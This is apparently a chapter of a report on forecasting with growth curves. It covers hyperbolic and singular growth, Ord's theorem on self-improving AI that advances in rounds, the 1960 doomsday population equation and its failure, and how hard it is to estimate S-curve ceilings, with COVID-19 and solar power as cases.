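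Kurzweil wanted a curve that rises faster than an exponential because he had plotted 49 calculators and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. His fitted formula multiplies the growth rate by 3.4 each century, giving a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000 and four months in 2100. Although he did more than most to make "the Singularity" famous, he wrote that growth rates would remain finite.

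Sandberg questions the assumption that spending grows at a fixed pace, since better technology would make the economy richer and allow it to spend more. He argues that any such feedback would bring the singularity back. That is true if spending rises as any positive power of knowledge, however small, but not if it rises only as the logarithm of knowledge.

### Feedback that comes in rounds

In all these equations, each gain speeds up further growth immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl builds up in steps. In AI research the steps may last months or years, because a developer has to finish training a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one turn of the loop the generation time.

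Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and once a year increases by the square of its current size. It goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million, which is roughly double-exponential growth. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the yearly version has only reached 2.

No rule for the gains can produce a singularity while rounds last a year, because only finitely many rounds finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum, such as an hour. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. A process that improves in rounds has a singularity if it meets both of these conditions, and not otherwise:

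- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A singularity, meaning that the quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date, occurs exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity. If the lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any date, so the quantity is finite on every date. If the gains add up to a finite number, the quantity can never pass its starting size plus that number. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and their gains carry the quantity past every finite level before then.

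To meet the first condition, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 ... years do this, since they are all over in two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... years do not, because their sum grows without limit and the process can go on for ever. About 12,000 of these rounds fit into the first ten years, by which time a round takes 43 minutes.

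Doubling times can fall while generation times stay the same, so one can't be used in place of the other. In the fifth year of the squaring example, the quantity grows 1,807-fold, doubling every 34 days on average, though each round still takes a year. A doubling time that falls towards zero is a sign of super-exponential growth, but it doesn't show that there will be a singularity.

The theorem can also mislead, since it concerns only what happens eventually. Ord compares two processes to show how little the size of the gains matters to whether a singularity occurs. In the first, round n takes time proportional to 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and each adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. But if A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year in both, then after just over two years A has passed 10^600 in the first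 process and reached about 3 in the second. The second takes about a century to reach infinity, so the first matters more to anyone planning for the next decade.

### From a slow exponential to a fast one

In the example of computers that speed up their own designers, the singularity requires factories to produce new generations of chips within days, then seconds, then less. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing the next kind of machine for printing chips. Improving a model's main training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

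*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI systems, argues that a larger gain in one round may not shorten the next round at all, and that the growing effort of checking each new system could slow the process.

Ord thinks it plausible that capability would improve by a roughly constant factor in each round. If so, he expects growth to go through four phases. At first, human research drives slow exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, it levels off at a ceiling.

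As an invented example, suppose that each round improves a system by 10%, that the first round takes a year, and that each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into ten years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The system reaches that limit after 24 rounds, in a little over nine years, when it is about ten times as capable as at the start. Until then, its capability exactly follows a hyperbola with a singularity in year ten. Afterwards it grows 3.1-fold a year, and by year 20 the system is about two million times as capable as at the start, if it hasn't reached a ceiling.

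An explosion could happen and still stop well below any physical limit. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what other designs could achieve, and that training data may lack some kinds of knowledge.

In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that AI systems improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule one out. He doesn't find the lack of a singularity reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

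### The objection that nothing becomes infinite

Some economists reject exponents above 1 in advance. Sandberg describes a 2007 paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen which argues that, in a believable history, knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and was not zero at any finite date in the past. Only r = 1 meets both conditions, because an exponent above 1 breaks the first, and with an exponent below 1 the curve reaches zero when traced backwards.

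The argument works only if one equation has to describe the whole of history. Sandberg rejects that assumption and compares the growth models with Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, yet astronomers can safely use it for planets. Where a model gives an infinity, something it leaves out must take over.

In 1985, Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations break down nearby. He considered the continued fall in computing costs the assumption in his own result most likely to fail. His forecast was finite: with spending at the middle level, he thought the effective scientific community would very likely grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years before the calculated date.

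On this reading, the model must fail by t*, or earlier if the quantity has a known ceiling. If a quantity now growing at 7% a year with r = 1.1 can't grow more than a million-fold, the model must fail at least 36 years before t*. With r = 2, the same ceiling moves the latest possible failure only 7.5 minutes earlier than t*.

This answers the objection, but a model that must break down can't be used to predict whether a plateau, a fast exponential or a collapse comes next. It is also hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any failed prediction by saying the breakdown came early. To make it testable, they have to say in advance, as Solomonoff did, how much growth they expect before it fails.

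### Why local measurements can't settle the question

A forecaster can estimate r from recent data by measuring how much the yearly increase rises when the quantity rises by 1%. If r is constant, this is enough to calculate t*. But the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every size up to infinity, and data cover only the sizes the quantity has already reached. The feedback may become stronger or weaker at larger sizes.

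Even a perfect measurement of r can produce a date for a singularity that never comes. If a quantity follows the A log A growth rule, now has size 1,000 and is growing at 7% a year, its measured exponent is 1 + 1/ln(1,000), or 1.145, and the formula puts the singularity 99 years away. After those 99 years the quantity is still finite, having grown about 140,000-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for exponential growth at a constant 7%.

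The formula can also overestimate the time left before a singularity. In Moravec's model of people and computers working together, the measured exponent ten years before the singularity is 1.03, and the formula then gives a wait of 89 years.

Ord therefore treats an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for a coming singularity, and an exponent below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also recommends looking at how the exponent is changing. That would help in both of these examples, because the exponent falls towards 1 under the A log A rule and rises towards 2 in Moravec's model. But the differences are small near the boundary, and measurements of AI capability are rough. He suggests that governments might require leading AI developers to report their generation times, since a lower limit on those times would rule out a singularity however fast capability was growing.

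## World population and output as a test of hyperbolic growth

World population is the best-documented example of a quantity that grew hyperbolically for centuries and then stopped doing so. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published an equation for this growth that dated the singularity to 13 November 2026, with a margin of error. A month before that date, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at about 8.3 billion.

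### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, which leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, accepted this for creatures that can only compete with each other. But they argued that people can communicate and form coalitions until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be safer and better fed, and its growth rate would rise with its size.

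They assumed that the growth rate varies as N^(1/k), where N is the population, and let the data determine k. In the feedback equation this means r = 1 + 1/k. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that looked like copies of another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the calendar year. With k at 0.990, r is 2.01, which is almost exactly the hyperbola with r = 2. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. On such a curve each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity, so the next one after 1960 would take 34 years and the one after that 17.

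The singularity falls at 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, or between mid-2021 and mid-2032. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, but the uncertainty is too large to identify a day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact date was a joke.

Von Foerster and colleagues supported their forecast with a kind of hindcast. They wrote that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. The shrinking errors show only that the equation had kept working up to then. The margin of 5.5 years assumes that it would keep working, so it leaves out the biggest risk in the forecast, which is that the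 equation would stop working.

Run backwards, the equation gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and colleagues treated this result lightheartedly. They remarked that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, so they knew the equation depended on conditions that had not always held.

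### The forecast against the count

The table sets the formula beside United Nations figures. The growth rates are yearly averages over the ten years before each date.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
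| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

For more than 30 years the formula underestimated world population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. In *Papers on World Population*, the systems scientist Umpleby lists a 1975 article called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula's estimates later became far too high, reaching 205 billion people for the first day of 2026.

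Accounts differ on when the formula failed. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), it tracked population closely until the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. Both dates make sense, because the first fits the growth rate and the second fits the total. Population grew faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s and built up a lead of about 12%. Its growth rate fell below the formula's during the 1970s, but the lead took until the mid-1990s to run out. The forecast total therefore looked almost perfect in 1994, when the formula's growth rate was already twice the real one. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the failure about 20 years earlier than comparing totals.

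### The demographic transition

World population stopped following the hyperbolic curve because of the demographic transition, a society's passage from many births and many early deaths to few of both. Deaths fall first, as water gets cleaner, food more reliable and medicine better, while couples go on having large families. The gap between births and deaths produced the record growth of the 1960s, a little over 2% a year. Births fall later, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them, schooling makes each child more expensive, women with an education and a wage tend to start families later, and contraception lets couples stop when they want to.

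Hart (2026) reports in *News just in* that women had five children on average in 1960, and there were 32 births a year for every 1,000 people. Women now have 2.2 children on average, and there are 16 births per 1,000. The world's population doubled from 2 to 4 billion between 1926 and 1974, and doubled again to 8 billion by 2022, taking 48 years each time. The growth rate rose during the first doubling and fell during the second, so the growth was not exponential, even though equal doubling times normally suggest that it is. Current projections show the population peaking at about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

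The demographic transition happened at different times in different places, which helps explain why it took so long to appear in the world totals. According to TechSpot, the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s. By the 1980s, people in developed countries were having too few children to replace themselves, and the transition was speeding up in the developing world.

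### What the 1960 paper expected

In 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall revisited the forecast in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", published in *Science*, where the forecast had first appeared. TechSpot, in a report that links to his article, says the equation was more accurate than the conventional forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. It adds that critics faulted the equation for leaving out economic and technological adaptation.

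Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, thinks this takes the paper too literally. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he argues that von Foerster and his coauthors never believed in the singularity and expected some social, biological or ecological limit to stop growth first. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to model an adapting system as though its rules never changed, and to persuade people to act before they reached the planet's limits.

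The record supports Rocha on intent. The paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat that would hold the population steady. It calculates that this mechanism would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. TIME's report on the paper, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, said that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and wanted birth control. Cohen's complaint to Gibbs, that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children, is true of the equation but unfair to the paper. Birth rates fell by almost exactly the amount the paper prescribed. Governments contributed, China's most of all, but couples mostly chose to have fewer children without the heavy taxes on large families that the paper mentions.

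Even so, the authors' expectations did not help anyone forecast the population of 2020, because the equation includes no limit on growth and the paper does not estimate when one would take effect. Alongside the joke, von Foerster and colleagues also made a serious forecast, concluding "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. That forecast has held up well so far.

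### Kremer's mechanism

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered a more exact reason for growth to accelerate than a coalition against nature. Any number of farmers can use an idea such as the plough, so a society's technology depends on its total number of ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate. For most of history, better technology also led to a larger population. When a new plough raised harvests, more children survived, until food per person was back near subsistence. Population therefore rose in step with technology, and its growth rate was proportional to its size, which is the rule r = 2.

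In Jones's equation for ideas, Kremer's basic model sets both λ and φ to 1, so researchers never duplicate each other's work and old ideas help as much as they would under exponential growth. Growth can still be hyperbolic under less generous assumptions. If population is proportional to technology and λ is 1, the exponent is 1 + φ, and growth is hyperbolic whenever φ is above zero, because more people make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

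Kremer compared population growth rates with population sizes from one million BC to 1990. In his main estimate, each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher. The doomsday equation implies nearly the same relation, with growth of 0.05% a year at 100 million people, 0.5% at 1 billion and 1.6% at 3 billion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both rest on many of the same historical guesses. The relation also no longer holds. At 7.9 billion people, it implies growth of about 4% a year, but the actual rate is around 1%. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations data up to 2023 weakens Kremer's result. The new observations cover a tiny part of the timeline but strongly affect the estimate because they include the largest populations.

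His other test does not depend on the shape of a curve. Around 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the seas and cut off several groups of people who had until then lived by similar means. From that point each region had to rely on its own inventors. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them, and population density is a measure of how far each had got. Kremer's figures for about the year 1500 are:

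| Region | People per square kilometre |
|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 0.4 |
| Australia | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | between 0.02 and 0.07 |
| Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland | none left |

The order is broadly what he predicted. The Americas had nearly half the land area of the Old World and about a twelfth of its population density, and the small group on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The densities of Australia and Tasmania are too close to rank, given how uncertain the Tasmanian figure is.

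The comparison between regions is better evidence than the long time series, because a simple upward trend over time would not produce differences between them. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Europe and Asia had far more large animals that people could domesticate, and Australia has little rain and poor soil. The comparison makes it likely that larger populations invent more, but it can't establish that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to population, which a predicted date for the singularity depends on.

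A different mechanism can produce the same hyperbola. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution*, treat population growth as the result of meetings between pairs of people, much as Volterra had suggested for sexually reproducing species, so r is again 2. This is a weaker account of human history than Kremer's. Few people have ever gone without children because the world held too few possible partners, and von Foerster and colleagues had already judged that competition more than cancels any such advantage in other species. Bellina and colleagues' curve still fits, so a good fit does little to identify the cause.

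Knowing the cause matters because it shows what could go wrong. Kremer's loop runs from people to ideas, from ideas to output, and from output back to people. The first two links still work, but the third has failed. From the early nineteenth century output outran population and incomes rose, and in time richer parents had fewer children. Kremer had allowed for this in an extended model, in which extra income raises population growth in poor societies and lowers it in rich ones. The loop therefore contained the means of its own ending, since the faster technology improved, the sooner people would become rich enough to have small families. (Some economists think AI could close the loop again, because output can pay for more machine researchers even where it no longer leads to more people.)

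### Singularity dates for the world economy

Output might keep accelerating after population growth has slowed. Bellina and colleagues use the finding that world output has varied roughly as the square of population. If that holds, output grows at twice the percentage rate of population. Since population's growth rate is proportional to its size, output's growth rate is proportional to the square root of output, and r is 1.5. Output then rises as the inverse square of the time left and reaches a singularity on the same date as population.

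The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette looked for such a common date in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001). They fitted power laws of the time remaining before a singularity, some with oscillations that get faster as it approaches, and concluded that population and output were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and took this as a sign that the approach to infinity was already slowing. They interpreted 2052 as the centre of a change to some new regime.

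A simple hyperbola that ends in 2052 should by now be growing by 1/26, or 3.8%, a year, and one that ends in 2062, the latest date in Johansen and Sornette's range, should be growing by 2.8%. World population is growing by less than 1%. For output, with r at 1.5, the corresponding rates are 7.7% and 5.6%, and actual growth is about 3%. The data have diverged from both curves, but this is hard to count against a forecast of only a change of regime.

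All these fits share a statistical weakness: they ignore the lasting effects of shocks such as the Black Death. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed this by adding random shocks to the feedback equation. The shocks accumulate, as they do in Farmer and Lafond's random walk for prices. Because they are random, the model gives a range of possible futures and a probability for each.

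David Roodman fitted a stochastic growth model to gross world product, the combined output of every country, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The fit was good, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from the previous observation. The estimated exponent was about 1.55, and the model made an explosion of output almost certain, with 2047 as the median year.

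Roodman did not expect infinite output. When he included natural resources that production uses up, his model projected that output would collapse instead of explode. He concluded that the model's good fit to the past is more a sign of an unstable system than evidence that growth will keep rising.

His model also fits recent growth poorly. With r at 1.55 and 28 years left until 2047, the formula t* = 1/((r − 1)g₀) implies that output was growing by 6.5% a year in 2019, but the actual rate was about 3%. On a smooth path to 2047, world output would now be about 70% above its 2019 level, but it is a little over 20% above. The gap predates the pandemic. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has mostly grown by 3% to 4% since. The random shocks in Roodman's model can explain a slow spell, but half a century of growth without acceleration looks more like a change in the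 mechanism than a run of negative shocks.

Other records produce dates close to the original one, but similar dates do not show that the records follow the same process. Korotayev found that lists of milestones in the history of the universe point to 2027 or 2029, and regards the resemblance to the population equation as evidence of a general law. Bellina and colleagues object that the two patterns differ. Population itself follows a hyperbola, whereas for milestones the number per year does, so the running total rises far more slowly, as a logarithm.

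### Separate eras and weak ancient figures

A record that bends upwards on a log scale could consist of several exponentials, each steeper than the last, rather than one smooth acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, the hunting economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. The growth rate stays about constant within each era and jumps when people adopt a new way of life.

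Hanson's reading explains two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries better than a hyperbola does, and it doesn't require a singularity. Each era multiplied output a few hundred times, which takes a little over a century at the industrial pace, and each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson nevertheless inferred from this pattern that a new era might begin within the next hundred years, with a doubling time measured in days. He called this a weak suggestion, which is about right because the pattern consists of only two transitions.

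The choice between Hanson's steps and a hyperbola depends on whether growth sped up within the farming era, but the figures for that era are poor. Ben Garfinkel's main criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) was that most population figures from before about 1500 are rough guesses, too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or stayed low until a jump around the Industrial Revolution.

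Early population estimates are too uncertain to provide a strong test of hyperbolic growth. Published estimates of world population run from about 170 million to at least 300 million for AD 1, and from about 250 to 345 million for AD 1000. Taking the lowest figure for AD 1 and the highest for AD 1000 gives growth of 0.07% a year, about what the doomsday equation requires. Taking the highest for AD 1 and the lowest for AD 1000 implies that the population shrank. Since even the sign of the growth rate is in doubt, these estimates can't be used to measure how the rate changed over the period. The doomsday equation gives only 95 million people for AD 1, well below the range that historians now accept, so the close fit reported in 1960 depended partly on the estimates used.

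Figures for ancient output are weaker still. Economists mostly obtain them by multiplying population by a guess at income per person that is close to subsistence, so Roodman's series is not independent evidence of early acceleration. Garfinkel's criticism removes the basis for claiming that one law covers 10,000 years or more, which was most of the reason to expect growth to follow that law again after a slow half-century. The criticism does not apply to the last 300 years, for which the evidence is much better and clearly shows acceleration.

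A recent fit falls between the two sides. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used figures from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, at about 0.03% a year. The growth rate then rose gradually, and from about 1700 the population followed a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko links the shift to hyperbolic growth to fossil fuels, because population rose linearly with the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. This relationship is suggestive, but more people also burn more fuel, so it does not show which caused the other.

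Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line when the reciprocal of population is plotted against time. Yakovenko finds that the data depart from that line in this century, and he fits them with a curve that peaks in 2030 instead of rising to infinity. That peak already looks too early, because on such a curve population would now be growing by about 0.4% a year, and it is growing about twice as fast. United Nations demographers, who project births and deaths separately, expect growth to continue for about another half-century.

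### A long record and a broken link

Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out that they were extending their record by only 4%, or 66 years beyond a record of 1,958. But the extension was reckless when measured in doublings, because their formula has population doubling about five times between AD 1 and 1960, more than three times between 1960 and 2020, and without limit after that. On a hyperbola, a short extension in years can lead to population sizes far outside the data.

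The years that decided the outcome were also a small part of the record. Rising output had led to rising population for thousands of years, but that link broke in about two generations. A mechanism can hold for centuries and then stop under conditions that had never arisen before, so the earlier data can't show that it will fail. No society before the twentieth century had combined low child mortality, mass schooling and cheap contraception, so no fit to earlier totals, however good, could have captured their effect.

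Forecasters who projected births and deaths separately did better than the doomsday equation. In the late 1950s, United Nations demographers did this by region and forecast about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000. The doomsday equation gave 6.9 billion, and the actual population was 6.1 billion. The demographers' method was not reliably better in the short run, since conventional forecasts were too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to TechSpot. But it included an explicit figure for births per woman, which could fall and which demographers could check against new surveys every few years. In the doomsday equation, the assumption about births was implicit in an exponent fixed at 0.990 by fitting 1,900 years of data.

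## Whether data can show which curve a trend follows

Most technologies have at most a few decades of measurements, and a forecaster can usually fit several of the curves described so far closely to every point. A curve's ceiling is especially hard to estimate because it barely affects the early data.

### How late a ceiling shows

On a logistic curve, the ratio A/(K − A) grows exponentially. So does K times that ratio, which simplifies to A/(1 − A/K). While A is tiny compared with the ceiling, this is almost the same as A itself, so it is the exponential that matches the start of the curve. It exceeds the logistic curve by the factor

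1/(1 − A/K)

An exponential that matches the early growth of a logistic curve is 1% too high when the logistic reaches a hundredth of its ceiling, 11% too high at a tenth, 25% at a fifth and 100% at half.

In practice the bend is even harder to see, because a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. Suppose one logistic curve starts at 1 with k = 0.3 a year and a ceiling of 100, and another starts at 1.01 with k = 0.29 and a ceiling of 1,000. They stay within 2% of each other for the first eight years. By year 30 the first has reached 99 and the second about 860.

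Real measurements contain errors. Multiplying the first curve by random errors of typically 10% gave these simulated measurements for years 0 to 8: 1.05, 1.33, 1.93, 2.82, 3.17, 4.23, 6.74, 8.23 and 9.56. The table shows how well curves with different ceilings fit these measurements when the starting size and growth rate can vary. The typical miss is the root-mean-square error on a log scale.

| Ceiling | Typical miss | Forecast for year 30 |
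|---|---|---|
| About 35 (the best fit) | 6.9% | 34 |
| 100 (the true ceiling) | 7.2% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 860 |
| None (exponential) | 7.5% | 5,800 |

The best-fitting curve has a ceiling about a third of the true one, and its inflection point falls near year 11 instead of year 15. The forecasts for year 30 differ by a factor of 170, although the typical errors differ by less than one percentage point.

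Different random errors would have given a different best fit. The next table gives the chance, over all possible sets of errors, that the true ceiling of 100 fits better than a ceiling of 1,000, where 50% is no better than a coin toss.

| Last year of data | Share of the true ceiling reached | With 10% errors | With 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 55% | 60% |
| 12 | 27% | 73% | 89% |
| 15 | 48% | 94% | over 99% |

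The data can distinguish between ceilings that differ by a factor of ten only as the curve approaches its inflection point. Even a clear slowdown wouldn't prove there is a ceiling. Sub-exponential growth with r = 0.96 and an initial growth rate of 30.1% stays within 1% of the true curve for eight years and reaches about 2,200 by year 30.

### Errors in fitted ceilings

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured these errors with about 35,000 fits to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the S-curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling was within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. The rule is hard to use in advance, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether the data cover half the curve. The simulated record above covers 28% of its best-fitting curve but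 only 10% of the real one.

Fits made earlier in the curve have larger errors and usually underestimate the ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 records of 50 yearly observations for each stage of growth. When the records ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 times the true one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55. The median fit placed the inflection point seven years ahead instead of ten. This bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

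Real products show a similar pattern. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the Bass model of first-time purchases to 12 innovations as new data arrived. Each 10% rise in the number of buyers so far raised the estimated ceiling, the final number of buyers, by about 5%. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible made these changes larger.

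Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and that noisier data make the bias worse. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He replied that the error was within the range he should have expected, which is fair, but it was also in the direction of the bias he describes.

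The logistic equation assumes that the growth rate falls from the start, and in a straight line as the level rises. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that a technology could instead grow exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and slow down only then. Two such curves with the same starting level and growth rate are identical until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it, so even perfect data from before that point can't show which ceiling is right. Fitting a logistic curve to those data still produces an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the slowdown.

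Early data may not show which curve a trend follows if early users differ from later ones. Enthusiasts may buy a new device at any price, so their purchases are a poor guide to how many other people will want it. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, two epidemics spread through populations with different levels of immunity and incubation periods. Case numbers were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

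Outside knowledge of a trend's growth rate can make estimates of its ceiling more accurate on average. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a curve, whose true value was 1, from five noisy points before the inflection point, and repeated the exercise 500 times. Their estimates averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. However, the estimates varied more when they knew the growth rate, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.14.

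### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Forecasting only the date of the turning point can also be difficult. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested this on the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. They added confinement at home to a standard epidemic model. In this model, infections peak and then fall if confinement is strict enough; otherwise, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. Cases bend downwards on a log scale either way, so the bend does not show whether infections will peak or keep growing.

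An epidemic model fitted to Spanish COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020 matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that confinement would bring infections to a peak. Its 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the last data point, so the peak does not show that the forecast was wrong.

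The uncertainty would have remained even with better data. When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to error-free data from a simulated epidemic that was still growing, many different futures remained possible. Even three weeks after the real peak, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

An epidemic can also have more than one plateau. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, shows American COVID-19 cases rising in two logistic steps between March and July 2020. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the first step could have estimated that step's ceiling correctly and still badly underestimated the total number of cases. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 study that used a logistic model to predict about 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

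### Which S-curves forecast best

The hindcast of 62 technologies described earlier included no curves with ceilings, but other studies have compared S-curves with each other. In 1993 Peg Young tested nine growth curves against one another and proposed using the characteristics of the data to choose a curve before fitting any.

Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, tested 17 models on 25 records of telephone ownership in 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and scored its forecasts for the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz curve and a version of the logistic called the local logistic significantly outperformed more complicated models such as the extended logistic.

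Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, found 29 models in the literature and tried to choose among them using simulated data. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models, grouped by when the inflection point comes, than to identify the best single model, so they recommended combining forecasts. In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, they concluded that no single model is best for every process and that simpler models tend to forecast better.

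The largest recent test is more encouraging. Wagenvoort and co-authors assembled records of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and used a curve between the logistic and the Gompertz. Its growth rate is

g = k(1 − (A/K)^β)

Setting β = 1 gives the logistic curve. The forecasts used β = 2/3 for every technology, which puts the inflection point at 46% of the ceiling. Those made when a technology was at 5% of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. The logistic curve did worse at every range. The Gompertz curve did slightly better at short range, but its forecasts were systematically too low.

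This supports using the experience of many technologies to forecast a new one. But the researchers started with 1,362 records and kept only mature technologies that had reached at least 80% of their ceiling. Every telephone market also fills up eventually. These tests show which S-curve to use for a technology that will level off, but not whether an unfinished trend will do so.

### The solar forecasts

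The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, expected the growth of solar power to level off too soon. For years, its annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that yearly installations would stay roughly constant or even fall. Constant installations would have made total capacity grow in a straight line, but actual installations kept rising.

The 2010 edition projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity for 2024. According to Wagenvoort, the actual figure was 1,852 gigawatts, ten times as much. The world had about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010, so reaching 180 would have required adding only 10 gigawatts a year. Installers had added about 17 gigawatts in 2010. At that pace, capacity would have reached about 278 gigawatts in 2024, less than a sixth of the actual figure.

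A plain exponential forecast would also have been wrong, though by less. Capacity grew by about 41% a year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached about 220 gigawatts. Extending that rate to 2024 gives nearly 4,900 gigawatts, about two and a half times the actual figure. Growth had slowed to about 27% a year between 2020 and 2024, which is slower than the earlier exponential but still much faster than linear growth.

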